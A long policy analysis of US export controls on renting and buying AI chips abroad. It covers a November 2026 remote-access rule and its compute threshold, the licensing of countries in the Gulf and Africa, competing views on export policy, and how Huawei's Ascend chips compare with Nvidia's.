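The rule already covered remote users. An applicant must show that the buyer checks its customers well enough to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security also asks for a list of remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela, or whose parent company is. A Chinese cloud company that buys H200s for a data centre in Shenzhen must therefore tell the US government who will rent them. Until November 2026, no general rule required this for a data centre in Riyadh or Jakarta.

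### Why renting lay outside the rules

BIS had held since January 2009 that a company selling computing capacity over a network exports nothing, and it repeated this in 2014 (the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The customer receives the results of a calculation but no controlled hardware, software or technology.

Chinese customers could still legally rent computing power for ordinary commercial use. In May 2025, however, BIS warned cloud providers that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

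The November 2026 rule works around the old opinion without withdrawing it. American export law covers a "transfer (in-country)", which includes a change in an item's end use or end user inside a foreign country. A chip in a Riyadh data centre can undergo such a transfer without being moved, if its owner starts using it for something else. BIS can therefore require the owner to get a licence before using the hardware to serve certain customers.

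The rule does not restrict Chinese companies' use of data centres inside the United States, as Rogelberg (2026) points out in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*. The same technique explains this gap, which is the rule's largest. Installing a chip in Virginia is not an export, and a transfer in this sense has to take place in a foreign country.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new control is section 744.24 of the export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls it "a logical extension of existing controls", since a Chinese company already needed a licence to buy the same chips. A licence is now necessary when all of these conditions hold:

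- Someone exports, re-exports or transfers AI chips, or servers that contain them. High-bandwidth memory sold on its own does not count.
- That person knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of compute, directly or indirectly.
- The compute is for a company with its head office or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.
- The volume exceeds 12,000,000 TPP.

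In the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and an official can infer it from a seller's deliberate failure to ask. BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers, since a shell company in Singapore with a parent in Shanghai counts as Chinese.

BIS decides these applications case by case. Alibaba would face a presumption of denial if it tried to buy the same chips for its own data centre in the Gulf, so American law still treats renting somewhat more leniently than buying.

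A customer's chips in linked data centres count together towards the threshold. Morrison Foerster describes data centres as linked if a network joins them so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Saudi provider rents 500 H100s in Riyadh and 300 in Dammam to a company from Shenzhen. The sites are each below the threshold, at 7.9 million and 4.7 million TPP, but if they are linked, their total of 12.7 million is above it. The availability zones of an ordinary cloud region are likely to count as linked, since providers connect them so that one can take over from another.

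The firm advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the machines for Chinese customers apart from the rest. It also expects companies to send BIS comments on how compute should be added up. One uncertainty is whether the compute of several unrelated Chinese customers is counted together. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to compute for "companies" in one place and for "an entity" in another. A data centre with ten Chinese customers renting 100 H100s each would be above the threshold if the customers are counted together, but well below it if they are counted separately.

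American export rules usually exempt a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up no more than a small share of its value, typically 25%. Section 744.24 has no such de minimis exemption. If a foreign manufacturer builds American chips into a larger system, the chips remain controlled however small their share of the system's value.

When a data centre switches its chips to serving large Chinese customers, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale. The restriction therefore also applies to buyers of second-hand chips and existing data centres, such as a Gulf fund that buys a half-empty data centre.

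**Recommender systems.** Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a person sees next, do not need a licence. BIS reasons that online shops and social media companies do not pose the same security threat when they use chips for this purpose. The exemption is valuable to Alibaba and ByteDance, which both depend on recommendations. Its limits are hard to enforce, though, because the same chips can rank videos at one time and train a language model at another, and an outsider who sees only the rental contract cannot tell which job is running.

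**Existing services.** Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that BIS would cut off their supply of new chips, which is a serious threat to a growing provider but less so to one that already has all the chips it needs. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments with Chinese remote users, so some operators may dispute that they did anything wrong.

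The rule took effect on the day BIS published it, but companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then change the details, including the threshold. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said they had never before seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau.

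### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

The number of chips needed to pass the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP depends on the chip model. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a customer with 757 H100s has 11,984,824 TPP and is just under the threshold. The 758th chip takes the total to 12,000,656.

Nvidia rates its Blackwell-generation B200 at 4,500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits without sparsity. Halving that gives 2,250 MacTOPS, and 2 × 2,250 × 8 gives a TPP of 36,000, so the 334th chip crosses the threshold.

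| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips that exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by industry standards. It fills about 95 servers, which draw roughly one megawatt at full load. Al Moammar, the Saudi company, is building up to 192 megawatts of capacity.

All the large rentals described in the first section would need a licence today. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan total 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia would be about seven times the threshold if they were B200s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips with slower links than the H100 but the same TPP, so that cluster was 2.7 times the threshold.

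The most a customer can rent without a licence is 757 H100s, which is more than enough to fine-tune a model or run a finished one for a moderate number of users. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.79 million chip-hours. On 757 H100s, the same run would take 2,790,000 ÷ 757 = 3,686 hours, or about five months, if it went as efficiently as the original. That excludes failed attempts and experiments. V3 is also two years old, and matching today's best models would take many times more chip-hours.

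A customer could also rent just under the limit from several unconnected providers. This would help little with training one large model, because slow links between distant data centres would leave chips idle. It would work well for running models (inference), since each request can go to a different data centre. The limit is therefore a better barrier to training than to inference, although BIS says it means to prevent both.

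### Which countries need a licence

The November rule also sets which destinations need a licence regardless of the buyer. It formally repeals the Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement and restores the earlier requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The licensing rules for Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt are again what they were in 2023. The UAE keeps the separate arrangement that BIS made when it moved the country out of D:4 in July.

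BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Companies with an American head office or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, which happens monthly according to Stan. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one for the same chips.

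None of the five is in the Middle East or Africa, but the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Governments that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system under the rule. The UAE could lose its new status through the last of these penalties.

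Nine African countries belong to at least one of the three groups:

- Egypt, in D:4
- Libya, Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, Eritrea, Zimbabwe, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, all in D:5 because of American arms embargoes

That leaves about 45 states outside the restricted groups, including South Africa, Algeria, Ghana, Senegal, Rwanda, Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco. Ethiopia needs an extra check because the US State Department restricted arms sales there in 2021, and the department's embargo list prevails where it differs from BIS's.

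Because the Democratic Republic of Congo and Sudan are also in D:5, the headquarters test and section 744.24 apply to their companies as they do to Chinese ones. A bank from Kinshasa, for example, needs a licence to install AI chips in Nairobi. Few Congolese companies, though, are likely to rent as many as 758 H100s.

The repeal also removes a set of licence exceptions designed for the Diffusion Rule's worldwide system, and the rule's control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. That control therefore no longer prevents a data centre abroad from sending a finished model to China. BIS kept its authority over foreign-made AI chips, wherever they are going. Without it, BIS would have much less control over chips shipped directly from Taiwan to the Gulf.

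BIS also tightened its checks on chip factories. It presumes that an advanced chip from a foreign factory is a restricted AI chip unless someone shows otherwise. Chip designers in countries where exports need a licence now have fewer ways to show that their chips are not restricted AI chips. The change affects Gulf companies that want to design their own processors, as well as Chinese designers working through third countries.

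### The Remote Access Security Act and the affiliates rule

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, so that BIS could control remote access itself. BIS would no longer need to identify an export or a change of use before requiring a licence. That would give the control a firmer legal basis, and it might let BIS control Chinese customers' access to data centres inside the United States. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026. The bill appears to be still pending in the Senate, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

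The November rule may have made the bill less urgent. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as an important step. But a later administration can repeal a rule far more easily than a statute, as the repeal of the Diffusion Rule showed.

The Entity List used to cover only the organisations it named, so a listed company could set up a subsidiary under a new name and go on buying. The affiliates rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations directly or indirectly own at least 50%. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025) explains that the shares of several listed owners count together. If two listed companies own 30% and 25% of a joint venture, the restrictions apply to it.

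The rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and was in force for six weeks. The Trump administration agreed to suspend it for a year as part of a trade deal with China, according to International Trade Insights (2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. The short extension may mean that the two governments are still negotiating over the rule.

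The suspension makes little difference to Huawei's access to AI chips. Its subsidiaries have a Chinese parent, so the headquarters test covers them, and BIS has named many of them individually on the Entity List. The affiliates rule would matter more for the ordinary servers, storage and software in a cloud region, to which the headquarters test does not apply. If the rule returns in January, a Huawei subsidiary in Africa that BIS has never named would need a licence for these goods too.

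### Five cases

The table applies the rules to five transactions as the law stood in early December 2026.

| Case | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba buys Nvidia chips for its data centre in Dubai | Headquarters test of 2023, confirmed in May 2026 | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| Alibaba rents Nvidia chips from a Gulf company's data centre | Section 744.24, if the total exceeds 12,000,000 TPP | The supplier or data centre needs a licence, decided case by case; no rule applies below the threshold or to recommender systems |
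| An Egyptian company buys Nvidia chips for use in Cairo | Licence requirement for group D:4 | Licence needed; the 2023 rule set a presumption of approval for such buyers |
| Huawei ships Ascend chips to Cairo | General Prohibition 10, as BIS interpreted it in May 2025 | Forbidden if the chips were made in breach of American rules, which BIS presumes |
| A Kenyan company uses those Ascend chips | General Prohibition 10 | Forbidden if the company knows of the breach; Kenya's place outside Group D makes no difference |

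Alibaba's Saudi joint venture is harder to classify than its Dubai data centre. STC's majority stake makes the ultimate parent Saudi, so the headquarters test does not apply and the venture can seek a licence for Nvidia chips as a Saudi company. Section 744.24 would apply if the venture then rented 758 H100s to Alibaba, or to a Chinese game studio that Alibaba had referred to it.

The Kenyan company might also rent Ascend chips that stay in Huawei's data centre. The prohibition covers "use" of an unlawfully supplied item, but BIS aimed its 2025 guidance at companies that handle the chips themselves. It is uncertain whether a business in Nairobi that sends questions to a model on Huawei's servers uses the chips in the legal sense. Under BIS's 2009 reasoning, the business receives only the results of a calculation.

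A Kenyan company could buy Nvidia chips without a licence, provided it had no Chinese parent and did not intend to rent them to large Chinese customers. American law therefore restricts Kenyan companies more for using Chinese chips than for buying American ones. The difference is smaller in Egypt, where buying American chips also requires a licence.

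## Four views of what export policy should do

Many members of the US Congress want to deny Chinese companies all access to American AI chips, including through renting. The Trump administration and Nvidia want American companies to sell so widely that Chinese rivals find few customers. The Chinese government objects to American rules that bind buyers in third countries, and Chinese companies also object, for their own reasons. Governments in the Gulf, Egypt and the rest of Africa want data centres soon and would rather not depend on one country for them.

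These views overlap, and the US government holds two of them at once. Their holders are also often arguing about different kinds of trade.

| View | Chinese cloud services sold abroad | Chinese AI chips sold abroad | American chips rented to Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | No settled demand | Warn buyers off, as BIS did in 2025 | Stop it |
| Competition | Outsell them | Outsell them | The administration restricts it; Nvidia favours broad access |
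| Beijing and Chinese vendors | Let buyers decide | Let buyers decide, without American warnings | Ordinary business, though Beijing prefers Chinese chips |
| Host governments | Keep the option | Keep the option | Income for local data centres |

### Denial

A trained model works the same regardless of who owned the chips. If the US government has good reason to keep H100s out of a data center in Shenzhen, the same reason applies when a Shenzhen company uses H100s in Jakarta or Riyadh. Mike Lawler, the New York Republican who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, told the House, "Our export controls are only as strong as the weakest link." A committee approved the bill 51 to 0, and the House then passed it 369 to 22, according to the Office of Rep. Michael Lawler's *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026).

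The bill has support in both parties. Lawler's partner in the House is Jasmine Crockett, a Texas Democrat, and the Senate version comes from Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was an original cosponsor. When BIS issued its remote-access rule in November 2026, he said in a committee statement that the best American chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

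The Office of Sen. Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) lists the uses of rented technology that the bill treats as most dangerous, such as surveillance that undermines human rights, offensive hacking, and training models that help with weapons of mass destruction or evade human oversight. Wyden also mentions economic competitiveness. According to Tan, supporters of the bill fear that Chinese developers will use American chips to match American models sooner and more cheaply, and then take customers from American developers.

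This case holds only if Chinese companies are short of good chips of their own, since otherwise they would lose little, and if renting chips is nearly as good as owning them. Tan largely agrees about renting, except for autonomous weapons and split-second battlefield decisions, which need chips on the spot. Training a large model and analysing intelligence can both be done remotely.

Supporters differ on how far to go. The bill would give BIS the power to require licences but would not itself ban anything. In *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (FDD Action, 2026), the advocacy group FDD Action argues for prohibiting such access and making cloud providers verify their customers' identities. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Senate is also considering bills that would let Congress review licences for chip sales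 to China and have the Commerce Department track where chips end up.

Some people who distrust Beijing as much as the sponsors do object that cutting off Chinese developers would weaken the US government's position. As long as those developers rely on American chips, the government can threaten to cut them off in a crisis. If it does so now, the developers will turn to Chinese chips sooner and the government will lose that threat. Tan calls cloud controls a lever that the administration can pull "only once". American intelligence agencies might also learn less about what Chinese developers are doing if those developers leave American cloud providers, from which US law lets the agencies collect foreigners' data. China can also retaliate, as it did in 2025, when BIS extended the Entity List to subsidiaries and Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, which American arms makers need for magnets.

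Supporters of denial reply that Beijing is already pushing Chinese companies to use Chinese chips and has shown little enthusiasm for the H200. They argue that the leverage is shrinking anyway, and that open access to rented chips makes it shrink faster because a company that can rent a B200 needs a licence to buy an H200 less. BIS also decides applications under the November rule case by case, so it can loosen or tighten access more than once as relations change.

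The reply is fairly convincing about Beijing's intentions, but a shortage of Chinese chips would strengthen both sides' arguments. Denial would hurt Chinese developers more, but waiting would also be safer because they could not quickly stop using American chips. The choice then depends on how much they gain from renting those chips in the meantime.

### Competition

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote American AI exports. The order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, aims to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, from the same month, describes turning America's lead into "an enduring global alliance". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wants to "make U.S. AI the global default" (*Exporting American AI to Create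 Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*).

Supporters believe that the first sale largely decides the later ones. Suppose Egypt's health ministry builds its systems on Nvidia chips. Its engineers learn CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and write programs that they would have to adapt to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. When the Nvidia chips wear out, it is easier to buy Nvidia again than to switch. Huawei would have had the same advantage if the ministry had started with its chips. Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, adds that the company that supplies the chips may go on to supply the software, security, maintenance and upgrades.

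They also believe that if American companies don't meet the demand, someone else will. Failing to meet it would be an "unforced error" that sends countries to America's rivals, according to the Action Plan, as quoted in PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*.

The administration's main tool is the "full-stack" package, in which a group of American companies offers chips, data systems, models, security and applications together. The order lets agencies support these packages with loans, loan guarantees, equity, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. That support could matter a lot in Africa, where Chinese contractors often bring credit from a state bank. The program excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher in *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). By November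 2026 the Commerce Department had chosen 33 groups, whose export applications get priority, according to Stan (2026) in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*.

The administration also makes deals with individual governments. Under an agreement of 23 November 2026, it will authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. Two-thirds are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate, and the rest are for QAI, the national AI company, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). This form of competition still involves a good deal of control, since the terms include checks on customers and on remote access, and BIS monitors how the data centres use the chips.

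Nvidia would go further. It argues that broad access to American compute ties foreign developers, including Chinese ones, to American technology. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wanted American AI technology to become the worldwide standard, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump announces AI Action Plan for the United States*. Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. His resignation weakens Nvidia's influence in Washington but doesn't affect whether its argument is right.

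The administration accepts Nvidia's argument for Qatar but only partly for China. It reviews H200 sales to China case by case, yet it now restricts large rentals. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November rule, it gave its aims as the worldwide adoption of American technology and the protection of sensitive technology. These aims conflict when a data centre equipped by American companies, in the Gulf or Malaysia for example, can't find enough customers from outside China and needs a large Chinese one to cover its costs.

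A third aim, avoiding conflict with China, sometimes overrides the other two. When asked why the Commerce Department had been slow to act against Megaspeed, Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

Some critics share the aim of competing but doubt that the programme will achieve it. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the programme should serve as economic statecraft rather than just approve deals that companies would make anyway. By that test, Qatar is a weak candidate for help, because it has plenty of money and American cloud companies want to build there. An African government that can borrow cheaply only from China is a stronger candidate. Supporters could answer that the order already provides for loans and guarantees, but the programme's success would then depend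 on how much of that finance goes to poorer countries.

The United States may also get little in return for these concessions. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy write that the administration greatly relaxed its controls on the UAE in July 2026, and that it is unclear what the United States got in exchange. Combs (2026) reports in *US to 'significantly upgrade' UAE's export status in recognition of defence partnership* that the official reason was the two countries' defence partnership. If that was the real motive, the change is poor evidence that competition with Huawei requires looser controls.

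Buyers may not want what supporters of competition hope to give them. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) argues that the Action Plan divides the world into customers of either the United States or China and would tie partners into dependent systems. Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* warns that selling everything as a single package may be harder, since many governments want more control over their technology.

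Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answers this by promising partners a "trusted, sovereign AI stack" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). A ministry could run an American system in its own building, under its own law. But sovereignty can also mean being able to change suppliers, and the strategic case for the programme depends on buyers finding that difficult.

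### Beijing and the Chinese vendors

China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which holds that every country, whatever its size or political system, should have an equal right to develop and use AI. The initiative opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. This criticism is clearly aimed at the United States, though the document does not name it.

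The argument as it applies to Cairo or Nairobi is about who has authority there. If an Egyptian ministry buys Ascend chips from Huawei, neither the buyer nor the seller is American, but the ministry may still be breaking American law under BIS's guidance of May 2025. China's commerce ministry called the guidance bullying and warned that anyone who carried it out, or helped to, might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions.

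A company in Nairobi that does business in both the United States and China therefore risks American penalties if it uses Ascend chips, and Chinese penalties if it cancels a Huawei contract and cites the American guidance as its reason. It is unclear how often either government would act against a small foreign company, but a bank or phone company would probably want a lawyer's opinion before choosing.

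Beijing also promises development. Its Digital Silk Road, launched in 2015, covers cables, phone networks, data centres and smart cities abroad, mostly through non-binding agreements. When Xi Jinping visited Cairo in September 2026, he and President Abdel Fattah al-Sissi agreed to expand cooperation on AI. American officials tend to see this as a strategy to spread China's way of governing the internet. But El Kadi, who interviewed managers at Chinese and American companies, found that Chinese companies in Saudi Arabia and the UAE supplied what the local governments asked for, and that American companies adapted in much the same way. That supports Beijing's claim that this is commerce, although the state loans and presidential visits show that it is not purely commercial.

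Self-reliance is the other half of the Chinese position. If the United States can cut off chips at any time, China has to make its own, and exports help to pay for them. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, in June 2025 that the United States exaggerated his company's achievements. He said Huawei's chips were still a generation behind and that it made up the difference by linking many of them together. The admission was unusually frank, but it also served Huawei's interests at a time when American officials were looking for reasons to tighten controls.

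The vendors' interests differ. American controls have kept Nvidia's best chips out of Huawei's home market, which helps Huawei sell its Ascend chips there. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance buy chips, and they have made an effort to rent American ones abroad. American controls hurt them, and pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese chips may hurt them too. "The Chinese position" on renting is therefore mostly the position of these three companies, and the state supports it only weakly.

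Beijing wants the United States to withdraw the rules that apply in third countries. Those would include the Ascend guidance and, by the same logic, the headquarters test and the new limits on renting. Buyers could then choose between Huawei and Nvidia on price and quality.

China's own conduct makes it harder for it to object in principle to export laws that reach beyond a country's borders. In October 2025 it announced rare-earth controls that would have required a Chinese licence for some goods made outside China and sold to a third country, if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The American rule on foreign-made chips works in a similar way. Chinese officials present their controls as a defensive response, and they suspended these within weeks as part of a truce with the United States. That explains the timing, but a government that objected in principle to such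 laws would not have written one, so it is safer to read the Chinese position as an objection to being subject to them.

### Host governments

The governments that buy data centres want computing capacity first. Egypt's second national AI strategy, launched in 2025, aims to raise the technology sector's share of the economy to 7.7% by 2030 and to support more than 250 AI companies. Egypt can train engineers without AI chips of its own, but they will then depend on foreign clouds, as Adeli points out. The UAE wants the digital economy's share of its non-oil output to rise from 11.7% to over 20% within a decade. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy calls for infrastructure, data and skills within Africa, and for AI that suits African needs and languages.

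They also want some control over data. The UAE's central bank requires banks to keep consumer data in the country, and Saudi and Emirati law both restrict sending personal data abroad. Gulf governments hope these rules will help build local industries and keep foreign governments from reading the data. The African Union's 2022 data policy framework puts more emphasis on letting data move between African countries, partly because few of them are large enough to support many data centres alone.

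Saudi Arabia wants to host other countries' data too. Its regulator published a draft law in April 2025 that would let foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi data centres under their own countries' laws. Such an AI hub would naturally seek Chinese customers as well as American ones, and then have to deal with the new American limits on renting computing power.

Host governments mostly want more than one supplier because competing bids get them better terms. In Egypt, for example, the US State Department began putting together a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft almost immediately after Huawei's bid for the government's AI data centres became public in August 2026. By mid-September, Egypt had announced a $1 billion data centre based on Nvidia technology, according to Lee.

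They therefore want Washington to give them predictable access to American chips, not penalise them for also buying Chinese ones, and let them decide whom their data centres serve without needing an American licence. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule failed to meet the first of these demands because it sorted countries into ranks. It caused a backlash among allies and partners, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. Adeli describes the Trump administration's approach as "negotiated inclusion", in which each government bargains for access. This suits the UAE, which has money to invest and a defence partnership to offer. Most African countries already need no licence for American chips. They lack money and electricity, which better export terms would not provide.

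Host governments may not be able to keep both American and Chinese suppliers, and two of the region's richest buyers expected to have to choose. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that his company could not work with both sides and was removing Chinese equipment to keep its American partners. The head of Alat, a Saudi state technology company, said in 2024 that the company would give up its Chinese investments if the United States asked.

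In practice, a government can often run payroll and websites on a Chinese cloud while buying American chips for AI. Chinese providers were already operating in Saudi Arabia when the Commerce Department approved chips for the state-backed Humain in November 2025. The US government has tolerated this arrangement so far, but it might become less tolerant if nearby Chinese data centres held Ascend chips.

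Citizens of these countries might object that giving their government a say over data doesn't give them one. El Kadi finds that Saudi and Emirati privacy laws have wide exceptions for security and the state's reputation, and that both governments have a record of spying on critics. Adeli says the Egyptian project would support military and surveillance work as well as a national population database. But this objection gives little reason to prefer American or Chinese suppliers, since El Kadi reports that both comply with local demands for user data.

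### Is there enough Chinese activity to worry about?

Lee belongs to none of these camps. She concludes that Chinese technology in the region is broader than it is deep, which suggests that the United States should not build its policy around that technology.

If she is right, that weakens the case for competition most. The administration justifies loans, faster licences and a better legal status for the UAE partly by the risk that buyers will otherwise turn to China. If China has little to sell them, the United States could ask for stricter conditions and offer fewer incentives. Host governments would also lose bargaining power, because their threats to buy from Huawei would be less credible.

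The case for denial would still hold, and might get stronger. It is about Chinese companies' use of American chips, and a Chinese company can rent a thousand of those in Malaysia without building anything in Africa. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill to stop Chinese companies* quotes a statement blaming China's AI progress on "American chips housed in data centers located outside of China". That could be true even if Huawei never sold an Ascend chip abroad. And if data centres in third countries have no good Chinese alternative, strict American rules are less likely to drive them away from American chips.

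Lee's argument is weakest on timing, because she mostly counts deals signed before Huawei offered its AI chips to foreign customers. The offers in Egypt and on Huawei's overseas cloud are only a few months old. Past contracts are a fair guide to who has won so far, but policy made now will apply to data centres that open in 2028.

### The facts they disagree about

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether the United States has any right to regulate a data centre in Nairobi. Evidence won't settle that. It can do more with five other questions:

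1. Can Huawei supply AI data centres abroad, with enough chips and working software? If it can't, competition is less urgent, host governments have a weaker hand, and Beijing's promise of free choice is worth little for now. Denial would also cost the United States fewer customers.
2. Do American limits push buyers towards Chinese suppliers? Supporters of competition say they do, and supporters of denial have to hope that the effect is small. A buyer who chooses Huawei because it is cheaper or brings a loan would not be evidence for either.
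3. What do Chinese companies gain by renting American chips? If they train their best models this way, denial has a strong case. If they mostly fine-tune models or serve customers abroad, the harm is smaller, and Nvidia's argument for keeping them as customers looks better.
4. Who can reach the data in a foreign-run data centre, and who can cut off the service? Americans usually raise this about Huawei, but a government that buys an American system has to ask the same thing about the United States.
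5. If Huawei becomes a real second supplier, what could anyone still govern? The US government can attach security conditions to chips in Qatar because Qatar wants those chips badly. With a comparable Chinese offer on the table, Qatar could refuse the conditions, and no one yet knows whether Beijing would impose any of its own.

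## Whether Huawei can supply AI data centres abroad

Huawei could probably equip a few small AI data centres abroad, but equipping many, or one large one, would mean taking chips from Chinese customers who already want more than it can make. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed any completed export of its Ascend AI chips.

### How the chips compare

Huawei offers foreign buyers two generations of chips. The 910B and 910C are older, and the 950DT is the new top model, due in the last quarter of 2026. The table compares them with three Nvidia chips.

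| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 6,250 | 64 GB | about 1.6 TB a second |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB a second |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 144 GB | 4 TB a second |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB a second |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 36,000 | 180 GB | 8 TB a second |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 54,000 | 288 GB | 8 TB a second |

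The 950DT does 1,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power for AI. That equals 500 MacTOPS, which gives the chip a total processing performance (TPP) of 2 × 500 × 8 = 8,000. For the 910C, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis gives 300,000 trillion operations a second at 16 bits for a system of 384 chips, or 781 trillion per chip. This gives the 910C a TPP of 12,500. The 910C combines two processors like the 910B's in one package, so the 910B is about half as fast.

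By this measure Huawei's new chip, the 950DT, is weaker than its old one, the 910C. Huawei shrank the processor from two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each to two of about 400, probably because smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect. But the 950DT has faster memory and can work directly with the 8-bit format that many recent models use, which the 910C cannot.

Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory, often matters more than TPP for running a finished model, because the chip has to read through the model's numbers again for each word of an answer. If a model takes up 70 GB, a 950DT can read it at most 57 times a second, an H100 48 times and a B300 114 times. The 950DT has half the B300's bandwidth, although its TPP is less than a sixth of the B300's. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two have the same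 bandwidth per dollar. The B300 can still do 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, which matters more in training.

Huawei's CloudMatrix system makes up for weak chips by joining 384 910C chips. It has almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's GB200 rack, which joins 72 Blackwell chips, but it draws 559 kilowatts compared with the rack's 145, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much energy for the same amount of computing.

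Huawei's next system, due in late 2026, links up to 8,192 chips. Any two chips in an Nvidia rack can exchange data at full speed, but Huawei cannot achieve this across thousands of chips. Its design puts 64 chips in a rack and 16 racks in a pod, and data travelling between distant racks shares connections with less bandwidth. A job runs well if the software keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips. Epoch AI says Huawei does not publish the figures an outsider would need to judge how well this works.

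Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in speed per chip to grow from about 7 times to about 17.5 times in 2027, and expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Somala and Bye (2026) note in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei presented a faster schedule for its next chips at its annual conference in September, but they still think it unlikely to catch up. An Egyptian ministry does not need to keep up with the best American laboratories, though, because a chip with half the computing power of an H100 can run an Arabic chatbot or read licence plates.

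### The software a buyer has to adopt

Most AI developers write their programs in PyTorch, a free set of tools that works with many kinds of chip. PyTorch does the heavy arithmetic using small routines written for one maker's hardware. These routines use CUDA on Nvidia chips and Huawei's CANN, first released in 2018, on Ascend chips.

How hard it is to switch from Nvidia to Huawei chips depends on the job. Huawei has connected its Ascend chips to PyTorch and to vLLM, a popular program for running trained models, so a buyer who wants to run a well-known open model may have little to change. Developers who have written their own CUDA routines for speed must rewrite and retest them. The Ascend 950 series makes that work easier because Huawei added hardware that supports CUDA's style of programming.

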